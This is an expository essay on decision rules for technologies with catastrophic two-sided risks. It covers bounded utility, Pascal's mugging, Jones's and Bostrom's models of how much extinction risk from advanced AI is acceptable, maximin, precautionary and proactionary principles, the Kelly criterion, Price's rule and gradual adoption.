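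The usual axioms of decision theory let a person choose what value to assign the Pasadena game. In *Complex Expectations*, Hajek and Nover discuss a proof by Terrence Fine that any finite value is consistent with those axioms. But by the same proof, someone could value the game above a version that pays more however the coin lands, and so choose the option that is certain to turn out worse.

### Whether the real future has an expected value

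Wilkinson argues that the problem affects real decisions. He assumes that every life counts equally whenever it occurs, and that the value of the future is the sum of the values of the lives in it. He imagines life spread across groups of planets so far apart that a disaster in one group cannot reach another. Each group may die out or found a new one. If new groups form at least as fast as old ones disappear, their expected combined lifespan is infinite, even though the actual total is certain to be finite.

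Nobody knows whether the average life in that future would be good or bad, so the value of the future has fat tails on both sides. Wilkinson's simplified version has a tail exponent of 0.5, like the technology with an expected value of +900 or −900. Making good lives more likely than bad ones skews the distribution but does not remove either tail.

He considers the objection that some physical event might destroy all the groups at once. He answers that such events may turn out to be impossible, and that any positive probability that his model is correct leaves the expected value of the whole future undefined. If so, expected value cannot rank any two options, even two breakfast cereals with exactly the same prospects. Wilkinson regards this as absurd and proposes extending expected value theory.

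One natural extension of expected value theory is to compare only how two options differ. Saving a child adds the same amount to every possible future, so it is an improvement even if nobody can value the future as a whole. The comparison is harder for a technology that changes humanity's chance of survival, because the options differ in their chance of reaching the future whose expected value is undefined.

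The weakest point in Wilkinson's argument is its reliance on possibilities that may be extremely unlikely. Sandberg and Manheim would reject unlimited growth on physical grounds, but they could not give it a probability of zero, and any probability above zero is enough for Wilkinson's argument.

### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* shows how far an unlikely possibility can distort a decision. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a reward worth a quintillion times as much to you. Even if you think there is only a 1 in a quadrillion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected reward is a thousand times the value of your wallet. If you decide the chance is smaller, he can promise more. The name refers to Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any earthly cost.

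Advocates of a technology could honestly make a similar argument. Bostrom's highest estimate of humanity's future was 10⁵⁴ years of life. A 1 in 10³⁰ chance of securing it would be worth 10²⁴ years, about three trillion times the remaining life of everyone now alive. Opponents could reply with an equally small chance of an equally long future of suffering. The decision would then depend on which of two tiny probabilities was larger, and nobody can measure either.

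Ignoring very small probabilities would protect people from the mugger, according to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*. But Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the usual version of this rule fails, because any outcome becomes improbable when described in enough detail. A happy decade could unfold in countless ways, each with a tiny probability, and a person who ignored them all would give the decade no value.

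An improved version of the rule for ignoring tiny probabilities ignores only the best and worst extremes of a distribution, but its threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, a chance slightly above it can justify giving up any certain benefit, while a chance slightly below it can justify giving up almost nothing. The rule would also help little with decisions about advanced AI, because people's estimates of the probability of disaster are far from tiny.

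### Bounded utility as a remedy

A bound on utility gives a different reason to refuse the mugger. If no reward can be worth more than a million times the wallet, a 1-in-a-quadrillion chance of any reward he promises is worth at most a billionth of the wallet. The bound also guarantees that every gamble has an expected utility, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it.

The guarantee requires limits on both the value of gains and the badness of losses. If only the value of gains is limited, the technology in the first example has an expected utility of minus infinity.

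Even when the utilities of gains and losses are both limited, the answer depends on the limits. Suppose that a gain of size *x* has a utility of *Bx*/(*B* + *x*), which is close to *x* for small gains and never exceeds *B*. Losses follow the same formula, with a minus sign and their own *B*. If *B* is a million for gains and 10,000 for losses, the technology's expected utility is about +707 with no caps on its outcomes. Swapping the limits changes this to −707. The sign now depends on a judgment about value, which people can at least state and defend, instead of a fact about the world that nobody knew.

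Nover and Hájek considered bounded utility as a reply to their paradox and rejected it. Beckstead and Thomas give the fullest account of the drawbacks of bounding utility.

### The price of bounded utility

In one thought experiment, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with a probability of 0.999. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

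Every trade looks like an improvement, but the last ticket is obviously worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three faults:

- **Recklessness:** giving up any certain benefit, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
- **Timidity:** sometimes refusing any increase in a benefit, however large, to avoid a tiny reduction in its probability.
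- **Non-transitivity:** ranking A above B and B above C, but not A above C.

Someone who maximises expected value will be reckless if value is unbounded and timid if it is bounded. Suppose *y* extra years are worth *y*/(*y* + 100), so that the maximum is 1. The best course is then to stop after five trades, with a ticket for 100,000 years. Those years are already worth slightly more than 0.999, so even an offer of eternal life would not justify cutting the probability by another thousandth.

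Timidity has stranger results than a refusal at that point, which may seem sensible. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life already has close to the maximum value. One coin toss offers 10¹⁰ happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. Another offers 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. The extra second of misery can outweigh the extra happy years, even though heads and tails are equally likely.

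If the total value of the universe has an upper limit, the importance of helping people also depends on how much good already exists. Beckstead and Thomas object that relieving severe poverty could then become trivial because of happy lives lived long ago in a distant galaxy. Applying the limit only to the consequences of a decision would avoid this result, but they cite work that finds problems with this approach too.

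They find a limit on how bad losses can be even less plausible, since another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less because many came before it. Such a limit can also encourage gambling with catastrophe. Suppose that losing *x* lives counts as *x*/(*x* + 1 billion) of the worst possible loss. Losing eight billion lives then counts as 0.89. Someone using this scale would prefer an 88 per cent chance of losing 10¹⁶ lives to losing eight billion for certain.

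Recklessness has problems of its own. Suppose two people each hold a separate St Petersburg gamble with payoffs in utility. Whatever the second gamble pays, its owner would rather have the unplayed first gamble. Yet the two gambles are identical before either is played. Reckless people would also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite benefit.

Beckstead and Thomas do not claim to have found a satisfactory solution. Bounded utility has a practical advantage for judging technologies because it always yields an answer, but assessors should report how that answer changes with the limits they choose.

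### Jones's model of growth and extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows how much this choice can matter. Jones supposes that an advanced AI system raises economic growth but carries some risk of human extinction for as long as it runs, and asks how long people should run it.

1. Let *g* be the yearly growth rate and δ the yearly extinction risk. Running the system for *T* years multiplies consumption by e^(*gT*) and gives humanity a chance of e^(−δ*T*) of surviving. To keep the model simple, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors consume the same amount for ever.
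2. Death has a utility of zero. Expected utility is therefore proportional to e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*), where *u*(*c*) is the yearly utility of consuming *c*. The size of the population and the discount rate affect gains and losses equally, so they cancel out.
3. One more year of AI adds *g* × *c* × *u*′(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is marginal utility, and costs δ × *u*(*c*). People should continue until the two are equal, which happens when *u*(*c*)/(*c* × *u*′(*c*)) = *g*/δ.
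4. The left side of this equation is the value of a year of life, expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption. American estimates put a life with 40 years remaining at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so the multiple today is roughly 6.

Jones sets growth at 10 per cent a year, about five times the long-run American rate. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, *g*/δ is 10, so people should run the AI until the value of a year of life rises from 6 to 10 times consumption.

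How soon this happens depends on the utility function. If today's consumption is 1 and utility is logarithmic, utility and the value of a year of life are both 6 + ln *c*. That value reaches 10 when ln *c* is 4, after consumption has grown 55-fold. With risk aversion of 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c* and the value of a year is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 after consumption has grown only 1.57-fold.

| Utility | Best running time | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
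|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| Risk aversion of 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| Risk aversion of 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, *g*/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so nobody with these utility functions should start the system.

In the most striking result, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction brings a fairly modest expected improvement. Logarithmic utility rises from 6 to 10 if humanity survives, but expected utility rises only to about 6.7. The decision whether to start also depends heavily on the assumed yearly risk. It changes when that risk is one-sixth of the growth rate, or about 1.7 per cent, which lies between the two risks Jones considers. He says he made up both as illustrations.

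Jones adds that poorer people would accept more risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes $20,000 a year, half the American average, values a year of life at 2.5 times that amount, or $50,000. If the AI carried a 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction, the average American should refuse to run it, but this person would run it for about five years and accept a total risk of 10 per cent.

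The same formula gives implausible results for people who are poorer still. Utility of 7 − 1/*c* is negative when consumption is below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. This implies that the billions of people who live on less than that would be better off dead, and few of them would agree. The model is therefore a poor guide to what the world's population as a whole should accept.

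### Infinite consumption and longer lives

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch and works out how large it can be before people should refuse AI. Without AI, consumption in the model grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. Jones also discounts the future by another 1 per cent a year, after allowing for births.

Even infinite consumption has only limited value if utility is bounded. With risk aversion of 2, utility cannot exceed 7 a year. At a total discount rate of 2 per cent a year, 7 a year forever is worth 7 ÷ 0.02 = 350. Ordinary growth gradually brings people towards the same maximum, so the future without AI is worth 325. Launching AI is worthwhile only if the chance of survival times 350 is more than 325, so the highest acceptable risk is 7.1 per cent.

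Halving the death rate makes far more difference than raising consumption. It reduces the total discount rate to 1.5 per cent, which raises the value of a permanent flow of 7 to 467 and the acceptable risk to 30 per cent. This is because longer life, like extinction, changes the number of years people live, while extra consumption soon adds very little to utility.

| Highest acceptable extinction risk | Risk aversion of 2 | Risk aversion of 3 |
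|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, death rate halved | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption, death rate halved | 30.4% | 26.9% |

With logarithmic utility, immediate infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economists prefer a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 1.

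Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI does not lengthen lives, a lower discount rate makes extinction worse and reduces the acceptable risk. If AI halves the death rate, Jones finds that a sufficiently low discount rate raises the acceptable risk above 90 per cent. He assumes a constant birth rate, so fewer deaths mean permanently faster population growth. He argues that this assumption is unimportant, but it evidently has a large effect on the size of the result. His alternative example, with a fixed number of births and lives twice as long, gives a limit of 50 per cent.

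### The limit on Jones's loss

Jones treats extinction as the worst possible outcome, so the loss in his model is bounded. The bound doesn't come from setting the utility of death at zero, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. The most that humanity can lose is the discounted value of the future it would have had without AI, which is 325 in the example. The gain can be bounded or unbounded, depending on the utility function.

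Allowing for outcomes worse than extinction lowers the acceptable risk. Suppose failure led to a future with a value of −*D*, where extinction has a value of zero. With infinite consumption and risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk would be 25/(350 + *D*). This limit would fall from 7.1 to 3.6 per cent if the worst future were as bad as the best is good, and to 0.65 per cent if it were ten times as bad. If nobody could put an upper limit on *D*, no positive risk would be clearly acceptable.

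The utility function, 7 − 1/*c*, also has no lower limit. It falls towards minus infinity as consumption (*c*) approaches zero, and Weitzman's dismal theorem depends on this property. Jones avoids the problem because consumption never falls in his model. The problem would return if the model included a failed AI system that left survivors in extreme poverty.

Jones acknowledges other omissions. Spending on safety might reduce the risk, and it might be worth waiting for that reduction. His planner also regards a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk than his figures suggest.

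Other economic models relate growth to safety differently. Bostrom describes work by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster growth can improve humanity's long-term chances even if it increases the danger at first, because richer societies can afford more protection. He also describes Houlden's extension of Jones's model, which includes progress on safety and growth from sources other than AI.

### How much to spend on safety

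Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, turns to the easier question of how much to spend on safety. We can answer it by knowing what people would pay to avoid a given risk of death and how far the spending would reduce that risk, without putting a value on everything AI might achieve.

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person in the United States. If the danger is spread over two decades, Jones calculates that spending 5 per cent of output a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how effective the spending is. In most versions of his full model, spending at least 1 per cent a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

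He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. The comparison supports substantial spending but not necessarily his largest figures. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 0.3 per cent risk of death would be worth $30,000 a person, roughly ten times what the country gave up per person. The difference may be partly because Covid mostly killed older people and no amount of spending could have prevented every death.

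The main unknown is how well safety spending works. If no research could make advanced AI safer, the right amount to spend on such research would be nothing, however large the risk. In an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones describes two dangers that might be reduced by different measures. People might use AI to make something like a deadly virus, or a superintelligent system might itself wipe out humanity.

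### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom's 2026 paper gives much more weight to the value of longer life. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal disease rather than to Russian roulette, since everyone now alive will otherwise die.

In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it increases their average remaining life if the chance of survival times 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when the risk of immediate universal death is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if life afterwards were also twice as good.

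The 97 per cent figure depends heavily on counting every year equally. In later models, Bostrom considers a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, and applying it to his simplest model lowers the limit to about 44 per cent. He also allows for extra years becoming less valuable as life gets longer. The mild curvature he uses would lower the 97 per cent only to about 93, but a firm upper limit on the value of a life would lower it much further. For example, if a further *y* years were worth *y*/(*y* + 40), nobody with 40 years left should accept a risk above 50 per cent, however long the alternative life.

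Averages also hide conflicts between people. If superintelligence added 20 years to every life, someone with five years left would gain on average at any risk below 80 per cent, but someone with 60 years left would gain only at a risk below 25 per cent. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor have reason to want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He suggests that giving priority to the worst-off would usually favour moving faster.

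Jones's point about certain deaths is especially strong here. If a gain in average life expectancy is enough to justify a 97 per cent risk that everyone dies, it also justifies killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would consider that monstrous. They might object that the victims had not consented or that the benefits went to others, and average life expectancy doesn't measure either.

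The mathematician Olle Häggström, one of the paper's critics, describes it in *full speed ahead* as mostly favouring haste and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's conclusions are more qualified than a reader might infer from the 97 per cent figure. In many of his models, the best choice is to pause briefly once the technology is ready, and he says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

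The paper's largest omission is future generations. In his forum post about it, Bostrom writes that he originally planned to analyse the question from their standpoint too, but left this for later work that "might never get done". Taking their standpoint could reverse the answer. Giving eight billion people an extra 1,360 years each would add about 10¹³ years of life, while Bostrom's most conservative estimate of humanity's future on Earth is 10¹⁸ years of life. If humanity would otherwise live those years, a 1 in 90,000 risk of extinction would cancel the whole gain to people now alive.

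*a simple model of agi deployment risk*, an earlier forum post, finds a similar gap between private and shared interests. Its author was surprised by how easily humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but concluded that selfish people who valued their own survival should be willing to accept even worse odds.

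## Choosing a decision rule when expected value does not settle the matter

People who cannot agree on the probabilities or sizes of a technology's outcomes cannot agree on its expected value, so they need another way to decide. An invented example shows how the main rules differ. A technology has a 90 per cent chance of a gain of 100 and a 10 per cent chance of a loss of 500. A government can release it, refuse it, or pay 10 for a study that shows for certain whether it is harmful, and then release it only if it is safe.

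| Option | Safe (90%) | Harmful (10%) | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +100 | −500 | +40 | −500 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Study first | +90 | −10 | +80 | −10 |

Anyone who trusts these numbers should pay for the study. If no study is possible, releasing the technology has a higher expected value than refusing it, but small changes in the numbers reverse this. Refusing is better if the probability of harm is above 1 in 6, or if the loss is above 900. Two experts who put the probability at 10 and 20 per cent would therefore give opposite advice.

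Refusing may also be dangerous. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of another disaster, such as a pandemic, that would cause a loss of 1,000 and that the technology would prevent even if it proved harmful in other ways. Refusing then has an expected value of −50 and a worst case of −1,000, while the figures for releasing the technology stay the same.

### Worst-case rules

The simplest worst-case rule, *maximin*, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires no probabilities. In the original decision, a government following this rule would refuse the technology. It would not even pay for the study, because it might spend 10 only to learn that it should refuse.

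If refusing could lead to a loss of 1,000, the same government would release the technology immediately, because the most it could lose by releasing it is 500. It would do so even if the chance of losing 1,000 were one in a billion. The decision under this rule therefore depends heavily on which dangers someone has thought to list.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, takes the best defence of maximin from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls thought the rule made most sense under three conditions:

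- people cannot assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes;
- they care little about any gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could lead to outcomes that they can hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives the example of a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the extra $50 is a poor reason to risk being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic, so that people cannot justify a precaution by inventing a disaster.

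One objection is that these conditions make the rule trivial, because anyone would avoid a catastrophe by giving up something they barely want. Sunstein thinks real policies seldom meet the conditions. Gardiner argues that climate change does meet them, because the world can afford to stabilise emissions. Sunstein replies that a nation that did everything possible to avoid the worst case would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty, so it would be unreasonable for people to care little about the cost.

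Economists have also objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Sunstein rejects this objection where the probabilities are unknown, because the examples usually used to support it assume that people know them. The objection has more force when people at least know that the probability of disaster is small, say between 0.02 and 0.05 per cent.

Some economists, including Milton Friedman, have denied that unknown probabilities exist, arguing that people's choices imply probabilities for everything. Sunstein answers that someone could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. Those choices are evidence of what the dogs believe, but not of how dangerous the cars are. Sunstein accepts that total ignorance is rare in regulation, and that officials can usually estimate a range for a probability.

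Knowing the range of possible costs and benefits can be enough to make a decision, even without probabilities. Sunstein gives the example of a technology with costs of $500 million and benefits between $600 million and $500 billion. Banning it would be a mistake because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This method fails when both ranges start at zero and have no known upper limit, as they do for a two-sided risk.

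Another way to decide without probabilities is to treat all possible cases as equally likely. With one safe case and one harmful case, releasing the technology is worth −200 on average. But if an analyst divides the safe case into six kinds of success, each with a gain of 100, the average becomes about +14. Sunstein calls the method essentially arbitrary.

He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15. Choosing the first makes sense if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, but not if people would hardly notice it. This comparison requires some idea of how good or bad each outcome is, but not of how likely it is.

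Sunstein warns that avoiding every worst case may also eliminate "miracles", his word for very large benefits. Maximin is therefore hard to defend for a two-sided risk, because people have no reason to care little about an open-ended gain. Someone with bounded utility might still care little about it if life without the technology were already close to the best they could imagine.

### The precautionary principle and ruin

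The precautionary principle developed from a German idea of the 1970s, when lawmakers acted against air pollution before they had conclusive evidence of the damage. The weaker of its many versions allow governments to act without certainty. The 1992 Rio Declaration, for example, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers such versions sensible.

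The stronger versions require caution. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature says that an activity should not proceed when people do not fully understand the harm it could cause. Under such a rule, the government in the example would have to refuse the technology. But if refusing could also cause serious harm, the same reasoning would count against both options, and the government would need another way to choose.

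Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this problem by limiting the principle to *ruin*, meaning harm that is irreversible and could spread through a whole system. They accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for any other harm. They would forbid an activity that could cause ruin unless its supporters could show with near-certainty that it was safe.

Taleb and colleagues' best argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate with repetition. If each exposure to a danger has a probability *p* of causing ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A risk of 1 in 10,000 looks acceptable once, but after 10,000 exposures the chance of ruin is 63 per cent, and after 50,000 it is over 99 per cent. Someone who accepts one such risk because it is small has the same reason to accept the next. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable.

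That conclusion goes too far because, as with Bostrom's urn, the odds can change. If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves with every exposure, the total chance of ruin never exceeds about 1 in 5,000. Some dangerous technologies also need to be used only once. Taleb and colleagues would reply that growing connections between countries are raising the risk of ruin.

They also argue that doubt about a scientific model is a reason for more caution. Suppose the harmful technology might cause a loss of either 100 or 900, with equal probability, instead of exactly 500. The expected value of releasing it is still +40, but a society whose total resources are 800 now has a 5 per cent chance of losing everything, up from zero.

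Critics often object that nobody could cross a road under such a rule. Taleb and colleagues answer that a pedestrian's mistake does not spread, and may teach others to be careful. They also reject the objection that people would have to take precautions against the Loch Ness monster, because the monster, if it existed, could harm only people at Loch Ness.

"The Precautionary Principle" argues for banning technologies that risk ruin, but this rule is less convincing when refusing a technology could also bring ruin. The paper favors removing the source of a danger over adding a new technology to control it, because the new technology may have unforeseen effects. It compares citing the risk of famine in support of genetically modified crops to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and argues that better economic and farming policies could reduce hunger. This is a good reason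 to look for a safer alternative, but if there is none, a ban on risking ruin gives the government no way to choose which risk to take.

Applying the principle also requires judgment about which harms could lead to ruin. Taleb and colleagues included the harms from genetically modified crops. Gardiner thought a worst-case rule was appropriate for these crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster said the same of nuclear power. Sunstein writes that both examples now "look badly out of date".

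### The Kelly criterion

A gambler can raise their expected wealth with every bet and still be almost certain to lose everything. Suppose you have a 60 per cent chance of winning an even-money bet, and you stake all your money each time. Each bet raises your expected wealth by 20 per cent, so after ten bets it is about six times what you started with. But there is only a 0.6 per cent chance (0.6¹⁰) that you win all ten and end with 1,024 times your original wealth. If you lose any of them, you have nothing.

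The *Kelly criterion* is to stake the share of your wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of what you end up with. For an even-money bet with a probability *p* of winning and a stake of *f*, that means maximising

*p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

For an even-money bet, the Kelly formula is *f* = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of winning and *f* is the share of one's money to stake. A 60 per cent chance justifies staking 20 per cent, and a 55 per cent chance justifies 10 per cent, the example in Putanumonit's *Kelly Bet on Everything* (2020). After six wins and four losses, a gambler who stakes 20 per cent each time is 22 per cent richer, but one who stakes 40 per cent is about 2 per cent poorer, despite the good odds. Because staking too much is so costly, *Kelly Bet on Everything* suggests that people who are unsure of their odds may want to stake less than the formula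 allows.

Scott Alexander applies this idea to technology in a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He considers science and technology excellent bets, and would accept occasional disasters such as leaded petrol or thalidomide because society recovers from them. But developing something that could destroy the world means staking everything. If people tried ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, they would probably suffer some accidents and end up prosperous. With ten like advanced AI at the same odds, their chance of surviving would be 1 in 1,024.

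The even odds are only an illustration, but the argument depends heavily on them. With a 1 per cent risk each time, the chance of surviving ten such technologies is about 90 per cent. One reader of Astral Codex Ten remarks that someone who put the danger from AI at one in a million, and the danger of civilisation-ending nuclear war at 10 per cent, should hardly let the danger from AI affect their decisions.

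Others object to the Kelly rule itself. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* rejects the common claim that the rule is right simply because people bet repeatedly. Over ten bets, a gambler who cared only about average wealth would still stake everything each time, since that produces the highest average. The rule is cautious because it uses the logarithm of wealth, which falls to minus infinity as wealth approaches zero. Taken literally, it would rule out any chance of losing everything, however small. Scott Alexander imagines that the first vaccination had a tiny chance of creating a deadly germ, but he does not think people should have refused it.

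A defence that relies less on the logarithm is that average results matter most to people who can share their losses. *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* makes this point about investors, who use index funds to combine many separate bets. Knight called this principle consolidation. Humanity cannot apply it to the loss of everything, because it has nobody to share that loss with.

Another reader of Astral Codex Ten argues that refusing a technology is the real all-or-nothing bet, because people can develop it in many small steps but a refusal is absolute. The point about small steps is sound where each step is small enough that people would survive its failure, and the Kelly criterion would favour raising the stakes gradually as long as the results were good. But a refusal is absolute only if it is permanent, and people can usually reverse it unless another disaster strikes first.

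On the logarithmic scale, the government in the worked decision should release the technology if its country's total resources are above about 730, and refuse if they are lower. If the possible loss of 500 is everything the country has, the government should not choose a full release. But if the gains and losses shrink in proportion to the size of the release, the best choice is a release at 40 per cent of full size.

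### The proactionary principle

The philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as an alternative to precaution. In *The Proactionary Principle*, he argues that the freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, so people who want to restrict a technology should have to prove their case. In a near-final version from 2005, also titled *The Proactionary Principle*, he says decision-makers should count the costs of restrictions and lost opportunities as fully as direct effects. He adds that any restriction should be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm and achieve as much as possible for its cost.

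More (2006) complains that under the precautionary principle, people treat human inventions with suspicion but take no account of what they lose through caution. He wants people to rely on science instead of popular fears. Econlib (2007) defends him with the idea of *opportunity cost*, the value of what people give up when they make a choice. Progress that never happened is as real a loss as an accident, but harder to see. On The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly adds that in a rapidly changing world, the losses from doing nothing may become visible only over time.

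Nuclear power may be an example. Scott Alexander's post quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that activists who opposed reactors in the 1970s and 1980s increased the world's dependence on fossil fuels and so contributed to climate change. A reader replies that reactors were already too expensive to finance under the market conditions of the time. The economist Joshua Gans (2024) cites a more measurable example, a study in which patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability law.

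The main objection to requiring evidence before any restriction is that some harms cannot be proved in time. The rule works well if the first accident is small enough to learn from, but, as Taleb and colleagues point out, evidence of ruin arrives too late. A good safety record does not remove this problem because, as in the collider debate, only survivors can look back on one. Econlib's conclusion that bold innovation has paid off since the year 1000 has the same limitation, since it is also drawn from a world that survived.

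More has a partial reply, because his principle prioritizes irreversible harm over temporary harm. But it also prioritizes more certain threats over less certain ones, which may lower the priority of an unprecedented catastrophe.

The gains and losses may also fall on different people. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, consider fossil fuel extraction, where companies benefit from acting early without bearing the full cost of contamination. People whose water is at risk have more reason to wait. How much evidence someone demands before acting therefore probably depends on what they stand to gain or lose.

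In the worked decision, More's principle could support doing the study before release, because the study costs 10 and avoids an expected loss of 50, which easily meets his demand for proportionate measures. He and a supporter of precaution could therefore agree to pay for it. They would disagree if nobody could estimate the 10 per cent figure, because each would then expect the other to prove their case.

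### Price's rule

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

Suppose a government ignores any danger with an expected loss below 1. It can ignore a loss of 500 only if the probability of that loss is below 1 in 500, and a loss of 1,000 only if the probability is below 1 in 1,000. In the worked decision, the probability of harm from the technology and the probability of harm from refusing it are each 50 times the limit, so the government should take both harms seriously.

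Price's best argument is that people already adjust their standards of proof to how much harm a mistake would do. Emergency departments treat many patients for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting the innocent. For the same reason, Price thinks that someone who wants to dismiss a catastrophic risk needs much stronger evidence than someone who wants others to examine it. He criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing warnings about human extinction from AI as "fearmongering" in a 2023 editorial when, in his view, it lacked the expertise to do so.

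He suggests commercial flying as a crude benchmark for AI. He estimates that about 1 flight in 10 million has a serious accident, and says the acceptable risk of a technology that could kill everyone should be no higher. Even this limit would allow an expected loss of 800 lives out of eight billion. NASA managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle with seven people aboard. To match that expected loss, the risk of killing eight billion people would have to be about 1 in 100 trillion.

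Nobody could establish a probability that small for a new technology, and if the loss has no known limit, no positive probability is low enough to ignore. Price's rule is then open to the same abuse as in Pascal's mugging, since anyone can demand attention by describing a larger catastrophe. He offers some protection by advising people to listen to relevant experts, though he accepts that leading AI scientists are on both sides.

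The rule is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for deciding what to ban. The resources an investigation uses are usually small compared with the possible loss, so a few false alarms do little harm. Price applies the rule to the danger of developing AI, but it works equally well for dangers that AI might prevent.

### Waiting and gradual adoption

Waiting is valuable only if it provides information that could change the decision. The study in the worked example is perfect, but a less reliable one could still be worthwhile. Suppose a study never raises a false alarm but sometimes fails to detect harm. If it detects more than one in five harmful technologies, paying 10 for it is better than releasing the technology immediately.

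Even if refusing could lead to the other disaster, the study is still worth 75 as long as that disaster cannot strike while the government waits. If it can strike only during the wait, the study is worth just 30, and immediate release, worth 40, is the better choice. Sunstein notes that the lack of information that makes delay attractive may also make it impossible to calculate the losses from delay.

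A government can also learn by releasing a technology gradually. Suppose it tries the technology at a tenth of full scale, loses at most 50 if it is harmful, and then either stops or releases it fully. Ignoring the cost of the delay, this plan is worth 85. But if the harm can spread by itself, even a small trial could lose the whole 500, and the plan's value falls to 40, the same as for full release.

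The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that increases growth but might cause a disaster. In their main example:

1. The existing technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one improves faster. Each sector of the economy can use either.
2. There is a 20 per cent chance that the new technology will cause a disaster. If so, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. Each year without one is therefore good news, and the estimated chance of a future disaster falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years and 3 per cent after 40.
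3. If the disaster happens, each sector using the new technology has a 50 per cent chance of being unable to switch back. The damage in these sectors continues for ever and is one to five times as large as what the technology produces there.
4. A sector should adopt the technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being trapped with it.

Sectors with the least to lose should adopt first, and adoption should speed up as people become more confident. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent. By the paper's formula, after 40 years the technology should have reached about 78 per cent of sectors at the 2.6 per cent rate, but only 30 per cent at the 3.8 per cent rate.

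This result arises because the damage grows along with the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future by 4 per cent a year. At that rate, a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 per cent a year has a present value of about 71 times its first-year amount, since 1 ÷ (0.04 − 0.026) ≈ 71. If the loss grows by 3.8 per cent a year, the multiple is 500. The future benefits grow in the same way, so a short delay matters relatively little. Faster growth can justify slightly more adoption in the early years, and it also favours faster adoption in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

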